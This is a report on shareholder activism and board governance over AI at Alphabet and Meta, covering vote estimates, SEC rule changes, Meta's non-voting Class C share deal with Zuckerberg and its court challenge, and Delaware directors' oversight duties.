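Meta's shareholders voted in May 2026, nine months after Reuters published the company's chatbot standards and two months after two juries found against it over harm to young people. Even so, only about a fifth of the outside vote supported a study of the chatbots' privacy risks, and about a ninth supported the report on child safety and pay.

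### Working out the outside vote

Alphabet's equal-voting proposal shows how the estimate works. The NorthStar Asset Management pension plan and Mercy Investment Services asked the board to move to one vote per share, with seven years as the suggested timetable. In millions of votes, the official count was:

- For: 3,847
- Against: 8,503
- Abstaining: about 20
- Total: 12,370

Support was therefore 3,847 ÷ 12,370, or 31.1%.

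Class B shares carry 8,358 million votes, and the estimate assumes that their holders cast all of them against the proposal, as the board recommended. Subtracting them leaves 145 million votes against and a total of 4,013 million. Support among the remaining votes was then 3,847 ÷ 4,013, or 95.9%. The proposal's sponsors used a similar method to estimate that 98% of outside votes supported it in 2025.

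The assumption could be wrong because Alphabet's directors and executives hold only 92.2% of the Class B shares. Other people hold the rest, which carry about 652 million votes, and nobody outside the company knows how they voted. If they all supported equal voting, only 3,195 million of the votes in favour came from Class A shares, and support among Class A voters falls substantially, to about 80%, which is still a large majority.

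The assumption is safer at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the Class B shares. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter by corpgov, removed only Zuckerberg's votes, ignored abstentions, and reached almost the same figures, 85.2% for equal voting and 32.9% for the training data report.

The estimate also covers only shareholders who voted. Nearly a third of Alphabet's Class A votes were not cast on this proposal, and Class C shares have no votes. Even if everyone who didn't vote opposed the change, holders of 66% of all Class A shares would still have supported it.

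Giving the founders' shares one vote each is different from excluding them, because the founders would still hold a block of votes, though a smaller one than they have now. With one vote per share and the same turnout, the equal voting proposal would have won about 79% of the vote at Alphabet, and the proposal for a training data report about 31%.

### Equal votes, but little support for AI oversight

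An estimated 95.9% of Alphabet's outside vote supported equal voting, but only an estimated 11.5% supported writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. On these figures, at least 84% of the outside vote came from shareholders who supported equal voting but not the AI proposal.

An investor can support equal voting and still oppose an AI proposal. Equal voting would make every Class A share more powerful without imposing any requirement on how Alphabet runs its business. Supporting an AI proposal means accepting that management is handling a particular subject badly and that a particular report or committee would help. An investor who wants the power to replace the directors may still trust them to organise their own committees.

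The Oxford Internet Institute's research project *Shareholder AI activism* attributed the defeat of earlier AI campaigns to technology companies' unusual governance arrangements. Founder control guarantees defeat at Alphabet and Meta, but it doesn't fully explain the defeats, because none of the AI proposals in the table would have won a majority of the outside vote.

Amazon is a useful comparison because it has no shares that carry ten votes each. A data centre and climate proposal there won 18.4% of the vote in 2026, while similar proposals won an estimated 22.6% of the outside vote at Alphabet and 22.2% at Meta. The similar results suggest that the estimates are roughly right and that outside shareholders at the two founder-controlled companies are not unusually reluctant to support such proposals.

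In the strongest AI campaign at Amazon, investors asked the company to check how customers, including police forces, used its facial recognition software, Rekognition. According to Ranking Digital Rights, an organisation that assesses technology companies' human rights policies, the proposal won 34% of the vote in 2021, 41% in 2022 and 37% in 2023. It failed each time, but a proposal about a specific AI product can clearly attract far more support than the AI proposals of 2026 did.

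### Why do most investors vote against AI proposals?

The way a proposal is drafted may affect its support. Glass Lewis argued that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. It suggested that fear of overloading audit committees may have reduced support for the AI oversight proposal at Alphabet. The water proposal asked for a report on a subject that Alphabet already covers, with figures for individual data centres, and used part of its 500 words to attack environmental activists.

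Voters seem to judge a proposal separately from who filed it. The training data proposal came from a conservative group and won more support than any other AI proposal at either company. Two other conservative proposals at Alphabet, on viewpoint diversity and content moderation, won less than 1% of the outside vote. Copyright and privacy lawsuits over training data could cost the company money, so investors who care only about profit had a reason to ask about the data.

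Investors often give a board the benefit of the doubt because directors know more than outsiders about the company's models, and a badly chosen report wastes staff time. At Meta, they also gave the benefit of the doubt to the directors responsible for AI. Nancy Killefer, who chairs the committee that oversees privacy and generative AI, won an estimated 91.3% of the vote excluding Zuckerberg's shares. By the same measure, Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee on pay and nominations, won only 56.3%, and John Elkann, who had missed more meetings than most directors, would have lost with 44.6%. Investors were willing to vote against directors, but apparently not over AI.

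Insurance Journal (2026) reported that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which run the largest index funds, have pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals. It also mentioned disappointing results from earlier campaigns and a political backlash in the United States. Since February 2025, SEC guidance has given large funds another reason to be careful. A fund that pressures management to change a policy, for example by tying its votes to the change, may have to file much more detailed reports about its holdings.

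Large index fund managers have enough votes to change the level of outside support noticeably. BlackRock's 2.5% of Alphabet's votes came to about 355 million, or nearly 9% of the outside vote cast. If it opposed the training data report, supporting it instead would have raised estimated outside support from 37.6% to about 46%. But BlackRock can't have cast all its votes against the equal voting proposal if, as estimated, only 145 million outside votes opposed it. Large index funds therefore haven't started voting with management on everything.

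Proxy advisers may also become less influential. Many fund managers have followed the standard recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis, so winning over one adviser could bring a proposal many votes. In 2027, Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a standard set of recommendations and offer clients a choice of approaches instead. Campaigns will then have to persuade more investors individually.

Most AI proposals ask for a report, and a company can publish one without changing a product. Hong describes a concern that voluntary statements of AI principles encourage superficial compliance and become "marketing window dressing". For that reason, an investor who worries about AI might reasonably vote against another report.

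The criticism that these reports are window dressing is fair when management writes about itself, but less so when a report requires new evidence. Vancity asked for a third-party assessment of Google's handling of AI falsehoods, which could have produced findings management didn't like. The proposal still won only 28.6% of the outside vote, so doubts about window dressing probably don't explain most of the opposition.

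### Google's contracts with governments

In the most prominent AI campaign of 2026, Zevin Asset Management asked Alphabet's board to report on whether gaps in the company's policies could allow governments to use its products and cloud services for surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting. Zevin filed the proposal on behalf of two shareholders, Denise and Gerald Bergman.

Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that more than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management supported the proposal. They held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. The day before the vote, the campaign also had the support of a much larger investor, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world.

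The proposal's main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to the proposal, the contract limits Google's ability to restrict how the government uses the service, which could conflict with Google's own rules against harmful uses. Investors were also concerned about Google's deal with the Pentagon and its 2025 decision to drop a pledge not to develop AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.

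Marcela Pinilla of Zevin said the investors wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Other supporters stressed the possible harm to Alphabet. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, pointed to legal and regulatory risks, and Joshua Brockwell of Azzad, a Muslim faith-based investment firm, said the contracts could put off talented recruits.

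Alphabet's board said that the company already had strong privacy controls, published government requests for data and had its cloud services independently checked. It also said that Google can't use cloud customers' data for its own purposes. This restriction protects customers, but it doesn't answer Pinilla's question, because the less Google looks at what its customers do, the harder it is to notice misuse.

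Some investors opposed the campaign on principle. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser that says it follows Jewish values, argued that the proposal singled out Israel. The proposal covered all governments, but Nimbus was the only government contract it named.

The proposal won 744 million votes, or 6.0%, and an estimated 18.5% of the outside vote. In 2025 a proposal on human rights in conflict zones won 4.5% at Alphabet, so the campaign may have gained some support, though the texts differed. Norway's support brought publicity but not a broad coalition. The training data proposal, which had no comparable campaign, won twice as many votes.

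### The SEC steps back

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal could send the SEC's staff a no-action request, asking whether they would object. The staff's answer didn't bind a court, but companies and shareholders usually accepted it and avoided a lawsuit.

On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most requests from companies to confirm that they could exclude a shareholder proposal. The staff cited a backlog after the long government shutdown, the number of other filings that needed attention and the guidance already available (SEC, 2025). The policy covered the season from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2025). Companies still had to notify the SEC before excluding a proposal, but they could decide for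 themselves whether they had a reasonable basis. A shareholder who disagreed could complain publicly or go to court.

The one exception was that the staff would still consider requests to exclude a proposal as improper under state law. This ground could have threatened advisory proposals in general if the SEC had accepted that Delaware law doesn't allow them. SEC (2026) recorded that no company had made such a request during the season.

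The lack of SEC review in 2026 seems to have mattered at Amazon. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. The numbers are small, and the 2026 proposals may have been weaker, but SEC staff had previously disagreed with Amazon often enough for the loss of their review to be important.

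The withdrawal can't explain the poor results at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet gave notice that it would exclude one proposal, as it had the year before. Meta made two attempts to exclude proposals in 2025 and none in 2026. Companies whose founders can defeat any proposal have less reason to keep one off the ballot.

The rule on repeated proposals is a bigger threat to AI campaigns at these companies. Under the version the SEC adopted in 2020, a company can exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject in the past five years and the latest vote, held within the past three years, drew too little support. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two, and 25% after three or more.

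These percentages include the founders' votes, so a proposal at Alphabet or Meta needs a share of the outside vote about three times the official threshold. That share is the official threshold multiplied by all votes cast and divided by the outside votes cast. The table uses 2026 turnout and assumes that every Class B holder votes against the proposal.

| Previous votes in five years | Official support needed | Outside support needed at Alphabet | Outside support needed at Meta |
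|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 15% | 16% |
| Two | 15% | 46% | 48% |
| Three or more | 25% | 77% | 80% |

The training data proposal went to a vote at both companies in 2025 and again in 2026, when it needed 15% to remain eligible for the next ballot. It won about 12% at Alphabet and 10% at Meta, so both can exclude it from their 2027 ballots. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concluded that it could return, but the article applied the 15% threshold to the third vote instead of the second. Alphabet can also exclude the AI oversight proposal, which won less than 5%. At Meta, the chatbot proposal passed the 5% threshold for a first vote, but the proposal on child safety and pay did not.

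A company doesn't have to use this power to exclude proposals, and Meta's recent restraint suggests that it might not. Neither company can exclude the proposal for equal voting, because it won more than 25% of the vote at both. The founders' extra votes therefore help to remove AI proposals from the ballot but can't remove the proposal to end those extra votes.

The rules may become even stricter. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (2026), a law article that opposes the recent restrictions, notes that an executive order by President Trump asked the SEC to change or abolish Rule 14a-8. Texas also introduced a million-dollar ownership threshold for shareholder proposals. Alphabet and Meta are Delaware corporations, so the Texas law doesn't apply to them, but a similar national rule would stop most small investors from filing.

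The article presents this as silencing ordinary shareholders, though specialist funds and advocacy groups write most AI proposals. Companies can fairly complain about the cost of answering them every year, but the low threshold also allowed an issue raised by two individual shareholders to come before one of the world's largest investors.

### Have losing proposals changed what companies do?

A shareholder proposal can influence a company without passing. According to Ranking Digital Rights, many people think 30% support forces executives to act, because a board that ignores so many investors risks losing their money. This theory fits companies where a large minority might become a majority.

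Shareholder voting is a poor way to change AI policy at Alphabet. Proposals for equal voting rights won 30.7% of the vote in 2023, according to the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), then 30.6% in 2025 and 31.1% in 2026, but the founders kept their extra votes. An AI proposal would need about 92% of outside shareholders' votes to reach even 30% of the total, and the founders could still ignore it.

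*Technology governance shareholder activism*, a study of fifty large technology companies, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found that shareholders at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised concerns about technologies such as AI and cloud computing, and influenced the companies' behaviour "in some cases". It describes their proposals as part of a wider social movement that turned to annual meetings because it had little chance of getting new laws passed in the United States.

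That explanation makes sense, but it makes the votes' influence harder to measure. If employees, campaigners, journalists and shareholders all press a company at once, a change in policy doesn't show which of them caused it. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police forces in June 2020, about a year after its shareholders first voted on the subject. But the decision came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and before the votes of 34% to 41%.

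A clearer success concerned civil rights rather than AI. In 2022 Amazon announced a racial equity audit. Tech Policy Press' *Dissecting Big Tech's Shareholder Showdown* described it as a concession to New York pension funds, whose campaign had gained strong momentum. Amazon's founder had no ten-vote shares with which to defeat such a campaign, so management had more reason to compromise.

Alphabet created its risk committee in October 2025, as it had agreed to do in a lawsuit settlement. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead credits one AI proposal, arguing that its request for AI oversight in the audit committee's charter influenced Alphabet before the vote. The dates contradict this, because the proposal's sponsors complained in it about changes that Alphabet made to its committees in October 2025, so they must have written it afterwards.

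Vote counts can also understate shareholders' influence. Shareholders often withdraw a proposal when the company agrees to part of it, so some of the most successful proposals never reach a vote. Private talks may also produce changes that neither side announces. But a shareholder's bargaining power in these talks depends partly on what would happen if the talks failed, and Alphabet and Meta know they would win a vote.

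The proposals do force directors to answer in writing. Alphabet's board had to defend its committee structure and its handling of training data and government customers to all its shareholders. Much of the detail came from reports Google had already published, but the replies record the directors' own position, which investors can compare with what the company does later.

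## What happens when directors bargain with a founder over control?

Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders of Alphabet or Meta, but the founders occasionally need something from the board. To create a new class of non-voting shares, for example, they need a charter change that the directors must adopt first. Google's founders asked for such shares in 2012, and Mark Zuckerberg asked in 2016 and 2026. Each time, the board appointed a special committee, a group of independent directors who negotiate deals in which the controlling shareholder has a personal interest.

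Non-voting shares let a company pay staff, buy other companies or raise money without diluting the founder's votes. If the founder also receives some, he can sell them for cash and keep his votes. Other shareholders receive the same number of new shares per share owned, but they have no control to protect.

| | Google, 2012 | Facebook, 2016 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares for each existing share | 1 | 2 | 1 |
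| Founder must give up votes to sell new shares | Yes | No | Not for the first 20%; for the rest, until their release |
| Extra votes end if the founder stops leading | No | Yes | No |
| Outside vote | More than 85% against | More than 70% against | None held |
| Result | Settled in 2013, issued in 2014 | Dropped in 2017 | On hold since November 2026 |

### Google's settlement

In April 2012, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told shareholders that paying staff and buying companies with voting shares would gradually undermine their control. The special committee agreed to non-voting shares. Its main condition was that a founder who sold one of the new shares also had to give up a ten-vote share, so neither founder could sell his new shares and keep all his votes.

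Google put the plan to a vote at its annual meeting that June. More than 85% of the Class A votes cast were against it, according to Libbey, but it passed because the founders' shares had ten votes each.

Shareholders sued, and Google settled in June 2013, just before the trial. It agreed to compensate holders of the new shares if they traded at least 1% below the voting shares on average in their first year. It also agreed to give public notice before relaxing the limit on the founders' sales. Google issued the shares in April 2014, and the founders kept control. The following year, the company itself paid $522 million in compensation.

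Because Alphabet now pays its staff in these non-voting shares, Page and Brin have had no reason to ask the board for another such change. Google's directors had therefore used up this bargaining power several years before the company had a chatbot to release.

### Facebook's abandoned plan

In December 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. Tri-State Pension Fund (2021), which later sued the directors, traced the 2016 plan for a new class of shares to his decision to sell shares for philanthropy. Without the new class, each sale would have reduced his voting power.

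*Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) defended Facebook's plan on the ground that the company "was not built to be a traditional company". The board said a founder-led approach was best for Facebook, its shareholders and its community. Unlike Google's plan, Facebook's would have let the founder sell every new share without giving up a vote. In exchange, he would eventually have lost his extra votes if he had stopped leading the company.

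The committee negotiated over an exception to that rule because Zuckerberg wanted to be able to take leave for government service. One of its three members, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg while the committee was negotiating with him. AzVision's *Facebook court filings hint at possible political future for Mark Zuckerberg* quotes several of the texts. In one, Andreessen wrote that the biggest issue was how to define government service "without freaking out shareholders". In another, he told Zuckerberg that a fellow member, Erskine Bowles, was "massively uncomfortable" with a leave in which the board had no involvement.

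Andreessen, who is still a director of Meta, was supposed to be negotiating against Zuckerberg but was sending him messages about where the other side was weak. Facebook was expected to argue that the messages were not part of a secret conversation. But Larry Hamermesh, a law professor quoted in PBN's *Facebook investors criticize Andreessen for conflict of interest*, said that if Andreessen had acted for both sides, nobody had properly represented the other shareholders.

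In June 2016, more than 70% of the votes from shareholders without a personal interest went against the plan, but Zuckerberg's votes approved it. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for at least another 20 years.

The company spent about $22 million defending the case and paid the shareholders' lawyers $68.7 million. Tri-State tried to make the directors repay the company and lost in 2021. The suit still achieved what the vote could not, because Zuckerberg and Andreessen would have faced questions about those messages at a trial.

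### Why AI spending brought the plan back

By late 2025, after nine years rather than Zuckerberg's 20, Meta had concluded that it needed outside capital for AI, according to Gerut. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta spent $34.9 billion on data centres and other capital projects in that quarter. For all of 2026, it expected to spend at least $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

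AI spending also ended the share buybacks that had protected Zuckerberg's control. For years Meta bought back enough shares to offset those it gave to staff, and his voting power rose from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in October 2026. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has bought back no shares for four quarters. Its share-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Managers gave the board much larger forecasts in May 2026. They expected Meta to need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, possibly starting that autumn (Rijo). Meta could borrow some of it, but would have to repay the loans on fixed dates even if the AI products had earned nothing by then. Selling shares would avoid that risk but dilute the founder's stake.

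Selling shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's control slowly. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion this way before he lost his voting majority. That is roughly 1.2 billion new Class A shares, equal to nearly half of all the company's existing shares. At about $670 a share, which corresponds to Meta's value of $1.7 trillion, raising $300 billion would have left him with about 56% of the votes.

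AI spending alone was therefore not about to end Zuckerberg's control, but it mattered more because he also wanted to sell shares. If Meta first raised $300 billion by selling voting shares, he could sell only about 70 million ten-vote shares before losing his majority, instead of about 110 million.

### Thirty-three meetings

The special committee included Robert Kimmitt, Meta's lead independent director; Charles Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed that he was a friend of Zuckerberg but said this would not impair his judgment. The committee met 33 times in eight months.

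Zuckerberg wanted to keep voting control, meet his pledges to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and be able to pay a large tax bill. Californians were due to vote in November 2026 on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. The tax on his Meta shares alone, worth about $228 billion, would have been roughly $11 billion. He told the directors he might leave the state.

Zuckerberg's strongest move was to tell the committee that he would not support a significant sale of shares by the company if it reduced his voting power. He had no formal veto over such a sale, because Meta's charter already authorised billions more Class A shares and the board could issue them without a shareholder vote. But he could have removed directors who went ahead against his wishes.

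The committee also had a strong bargaining position. Zuckerberg needed it to recommend the new charter, since a deal approved only by the full board he chairs would have been much harder to defend in court. At one point, its members discussed resigning if they couldn't reach an agreement. Their resignation would have forced him to find other independent directors willing to take over and to explain to investors why the first group had left.

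The directors used this position to ask for limits on Zuckerberg's authority, including terms that would eventually have ended his special voting control. He refused. In 2016, he had agreed to give up his extra votes if he stopped leading Facebook, so on this point the 2026 committee got less than the 2016 committee, which Andreessen's messages had compromised.

The committee then unanimously recommended the plan. It acknowledged that Meta had enough capital for its current needs, but wanted to raise money before competitors such as Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI used up what investors were willing to provide. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that investors were indeed becoming wary of spending on data centres.

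This explains why Meta might want to sell shares soon, but not why they had to be non-voting. In the same month, Meta offered investors $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares, along with preferred shares that later convert into common stock. The Class A sale would reduce Zuckerberg's voting power by only about 0.4 percentage points. Both offerings went ahead without Class C shares, so Meta could raise money by selling voting shares, at least on that scale.

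A better argument for Class C is that the directors had to deal with Zuckerberg's refusal. If they believed that he would block the larger sales and that Meta would fall behind in AI as a result, non-voting shares might have been the best deal available to other shareholders too. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, also points out that Meta could use the shares to buy companies and recruit AI researchers. But if directors treat a founder's refusal as a reason to approve the shares, they reward him for refusing.

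### The final terms

Shareholders would receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they held. The company would be worth the same but have twice as many shares, so each share would be worth about half as much.

Meta described the limits on Zuckerberg's sales in an October 2026 filing on the "Founder Alignment Agreement", a contract between him and the company. Consider a founder with 100 ten-vote shares, and therefore 1,000 votes, who receives 100 non-voting shares:

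1. He can sell 20 of the new shares straight away and keep all 1,000 votes.
2. The other 80 are "stapled" to his voting shares. If he sells one of them, he must also sell a voting share or turn a ten-vote share into a one-vote share, within two business days of the sale being settled. Turning one into a one-vote share costs him nine votes.
3. At the end of each quarter, 2.5 of the 80 become free of this condition, provided that he has worked full-time throughout the quarter as a senior executive or as the board's executive chair.

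The table assumes that he meets this condition every quarter and sells each share as soon as it is free.

| Quarterly releases so far | New shares sold | Part of his original stake sold | Votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 4 (one year) | 30 | 15% | 1,000 |
| 16 (four years) | 60 | 30% | 1,000 |
| 32 (eight years) | 100 | 50% | 1,000 |

If the founder stops leading the company, the releases stop, but he keeps all his shares and votes. He can resume the schedule if he returns to work. If he sells a stapled share without giving up a voting share, the company treats one of his ten-vote shares as automatically converted, though he has five trading days to correct an honest mistake.

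Zuckerberg would receive about 342 million Class C shares and could sell about 68 million of them immediately. The shareholders who later sued valued those 68 million shares at $23.8 billion, more than twice the tax he would have owed on his Meta shares under Proposition 40.

Under the old rules, selling a tenth of his stake would have cut Zuckerberg's votes from about 61% to 58%, and selling half would have cut them to 42%. The agreement lets him sell half over eight years and keep about 61%, if Meta issues no more voting shares in the meantime. He would then own 6.7% of the company. His part of a $10 billion loss would fall from $1.34 billion to $670 million, so he would have less reason to avoid a costly gamble on AI.

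Meta could also issue more Class C shares to all shareholders if its share price reached targets that its *Schedule 14C* (2026) calls "extraordinary". If those shares left Zuckerberg with more stapled shares than voting shares, the stapling rule would loosen, and he would have to give up less than one voting share for each stapled share he sold.

The deal also addressed Zuckerberg's threat to leave California. Barrett (2026), in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California*, reported that the arrangement depended on his staying for eight years. The agreement remained in place even after voters rejected Proposition 40, the tax that had helped start the negotiations, in November, two weeks after he signed.

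### Approval without a meeting

The board adopted the new charter on October 19, 2026, and Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved it by written consent the next day.

Google and Facebook had both held votes on their plans, which let outside shareholders show how strongly they objected. The 2026 plan was approved by written consent, without asking outside shareholders, so there is no similar measure of their opposition. They probably opposed it too, given how strongly they had supported equal voting rights in May, but some may have preferred non-voting shares to a company short of capital.

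### Delaware's 2025 law

Delaware's courts used to examine deals with a controlling shareholder more strictly. In 2024, the state's supreme court confirmed that such a deal got the strongest protection only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Without both, the defendants might have to prove at trial that the price and process were fair.

The state changed the rule in March 2025, a few weeks after press reports that Meta was considering moving its legal home elsewhere. For most deals, a controlling shareholder now needs only one of the two approvals. If a committee properly approves such a deal, a court cannot block it or award damages. Buying out all the other shareholders still requires both approvals.

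The committee must have the power to negotiate and say no. Its members must know the important facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence (extreme carelessness). A majority of its disinterested members must approve. The law presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence test. A shareholder needs specific and substantial facts to overcome this presumption.

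The process Meta described matches these conditions closely. A committee of "disinterested and independent directors" unanimously recommended the plan, and the board acted on its recommendation. Xu's friendship with Zuckerberg might not matter even if a court found that it affected Xu's judgment, because Xu's colleagues also approved the plan. Meta didn't need the second kind of approval, a vote of outside shareholders, which it would probably have lost.

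The law makes a special committee's approval more valuable to a founder, who can't easily do without it. This should give the committee bargaining power, since it can refuse. But the founder also helps decide who sits on the board that supplies the committee's members. Directors who refuse protect the other shareholders in that negotiation, but may lose their seats the following year.

### The lawsuit and the pause

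Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery in October, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. They brought a class action, a suit on behalf of shareholders rather than the company. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes their argument that "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control."

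They say he can sell billions of dollars of shares and stay in control, while other shareholders gain no influence in return. They also accuse the committee of failing to examine the plan reasonably. The second point matters more under the 2025 law, because the deal loses its protection if the committee was grossly negligent or acted in bad faith.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the new shares would give the company another way to raise money and more flexibility as AI drives its business, and that they were good for shareholders (金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026)). Meta can also argue that everyone receives the same number of new shares for each one they own, but a Delaware judge rejected that argument in a 2017 case about the energy company NRG Yield. The judge found that equally distributed non-voting shares still gave the controlling shareholder a special benefit, because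 they preserved its control. NRG Yield won the case anyway, because a committee and the other shareholders had both approved its plan.

In early November Meta asked for a full trial before January 19, 2027, when the new charter was due to take effect. Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* reported that the judge refused and set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily. By November 19, Meta had put the plan on hold, and the court was due to hear the case in April instead. dpa-AFX's *Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis* (2026) also reported the pause. Meta has not withdrawn the plan, so it may still issue the shares if it wins.

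The court had recently blocked a plan by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to preserve its founders' control. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that the court had also cleared the way for Cloudflare to seek an immediate review. Cloudflare may win its appeal, and its plan may differ from Meta's in important ways. But the ruling shows that the 2025 law hasn't stopped judges from intervening in such cases, and it gave Meta a good reason to wait.

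The delay hurts Meta if it really needs the money soon. In October it announced plans to raise $97.5 billion in equity. Until the court decides, Meta can still borrow or sell voting shares. Whether it does will test whether Zuckerberg meant what he told the committee.

### Was AI risk among the terms?

None of the published terms concerns AI risk. The agreement covers when Zuckerberg can sell shares, how long he must keep working and what happens to his votes. The board's stated reasons for the plan, which did not include the safety of Meta's products, were raising capital, paying staff, buying companies, creating a liquid market for the new shares and keeping his interests aligned with other shareholders'.

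The published accounts of the bargaining concern money, taxes, philanthropy and control. The committee may also have discussed AI risk in some of its 33 meetings. Songhurst, a member who also chairs the board committee that advises on balancing growth against risk, was well placed to raise it.

There are ordinary reasons for this. The committee's job was to negotiate over shares, and its legal duty was to the company and its shareholders. A demand about chatbots could have looked like an attempt to run the business. But Meta had agreed in August, during the negotiations, to pay up to $18.59 billion over harm to young users, so directors could have defended a product safety term as protecting shareholders' money. For example, they might have asked that managers report dangerous test results to independent directors before a release.

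The directors did get something for shareholders. Without the stapling rule, Zuckerberg could have sold all his new shares at once and kept his votes, as the 2016 plan would have allowed. He now has to wait up to eight years, and meanwhile keeps a large stake in the results of Meta's AI spending. He also has a financial reason to stay in charge, since each quarter of full-time work frees shares worth about $2.9 billion. Investors who think he is the right person to run Meta will count that incentive as a gain.

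The same condition is a drawback for anyone worried about Zuckerberg's judgment on AI, because it pays him to keep the job. The price targets for further Class C shares also reward growth regardless of how Meta achieves it.

AI made this negotiation possible by raising Meta's need for capital beyond what its advertising profit could cover. If the plan survives in court, Meta will be able to raise money and pay staff with non-voting shares, so Zuckerberg will have much less reason to negotiate with the directors again. If the plan fails, the directors will be able to bargain again, and Meta will probably need capital more than before.

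## Can courts hold directors responsible for AI harms?

Shareholders who can't win a vote can still sue. Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for learning about serious risks and not to ignore its warnings. A shareholder who thinks directors have broken this duty can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Such suits led Alphabet to create its board risk committee and brought Meta $190 million, but both ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the directors had broken their duties.

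### How the oversight duty developed

Lawyers call a board's duty to oversee legal compliance the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Caremark's shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches it. He also warned that failure of oversight was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

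Delaware's supreme court adopted Allen's reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won, because they had set up a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders could not show that they had ignored it. The court said that shareholders must prove one of two failures:

- The directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them.
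- The directors had a system but knowingly failed to monitor it, or ignored the warnings it produced.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, not if they were careless or their oversight system failed.

Judges dismissed most oversight claims early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about bacteria in the factories, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves. The case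 went ahead, and the defendants later settled for $60 million.

A Delaware judge ruled in 2023, in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, that officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. The duty usually covers only the officer's own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. A head of AI safety who hid alarming test results from the directors could therefore breach the duty even if the directors knew nothing about the results. Shareholders can also challenge what Mark Zuckerberg did as Meta's chief executive separately from what he did as a director.

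### Why a lawful gamble is different

Delaware courts don't judge whether a decision was wise if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. After Citigroup lost tens of billions of dollars on American mortgages, its shareholders claimed that the directors had ignored plain warnings about the housing market. A judge dismissed that claim in 2009 because the warnings were about a bad investment, and deciding how much risk is too much is the directors' job.

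A Delaware company may carry on only lawful business, so its directors can't knowingly approve an illegal product even if they expect it to earn more than the fine.

Directors can avoid liability even when their oversight is poor, as a case about cybersecurity shows. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in software made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. According to the shareholders, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A judge still dismissed their suit in 2022 because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law, and the shareholders had shown a poor oversight system but not bad faith.

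Suppose a company plans to release an AI companion for teenagers. Its lawyers tell a board committee in writing that many users will be under 13 and that the product will store their voices without the parental consent that federal law requires. The directors approve the launch anyway because they worry about losing users to a competitor. A regulator later fines the company $2 billion. Shareholders would have a strong claim against the directors, because the written warning would be evidence that the directors knowingly let the company break the law, and the fine would be the resulting loss.

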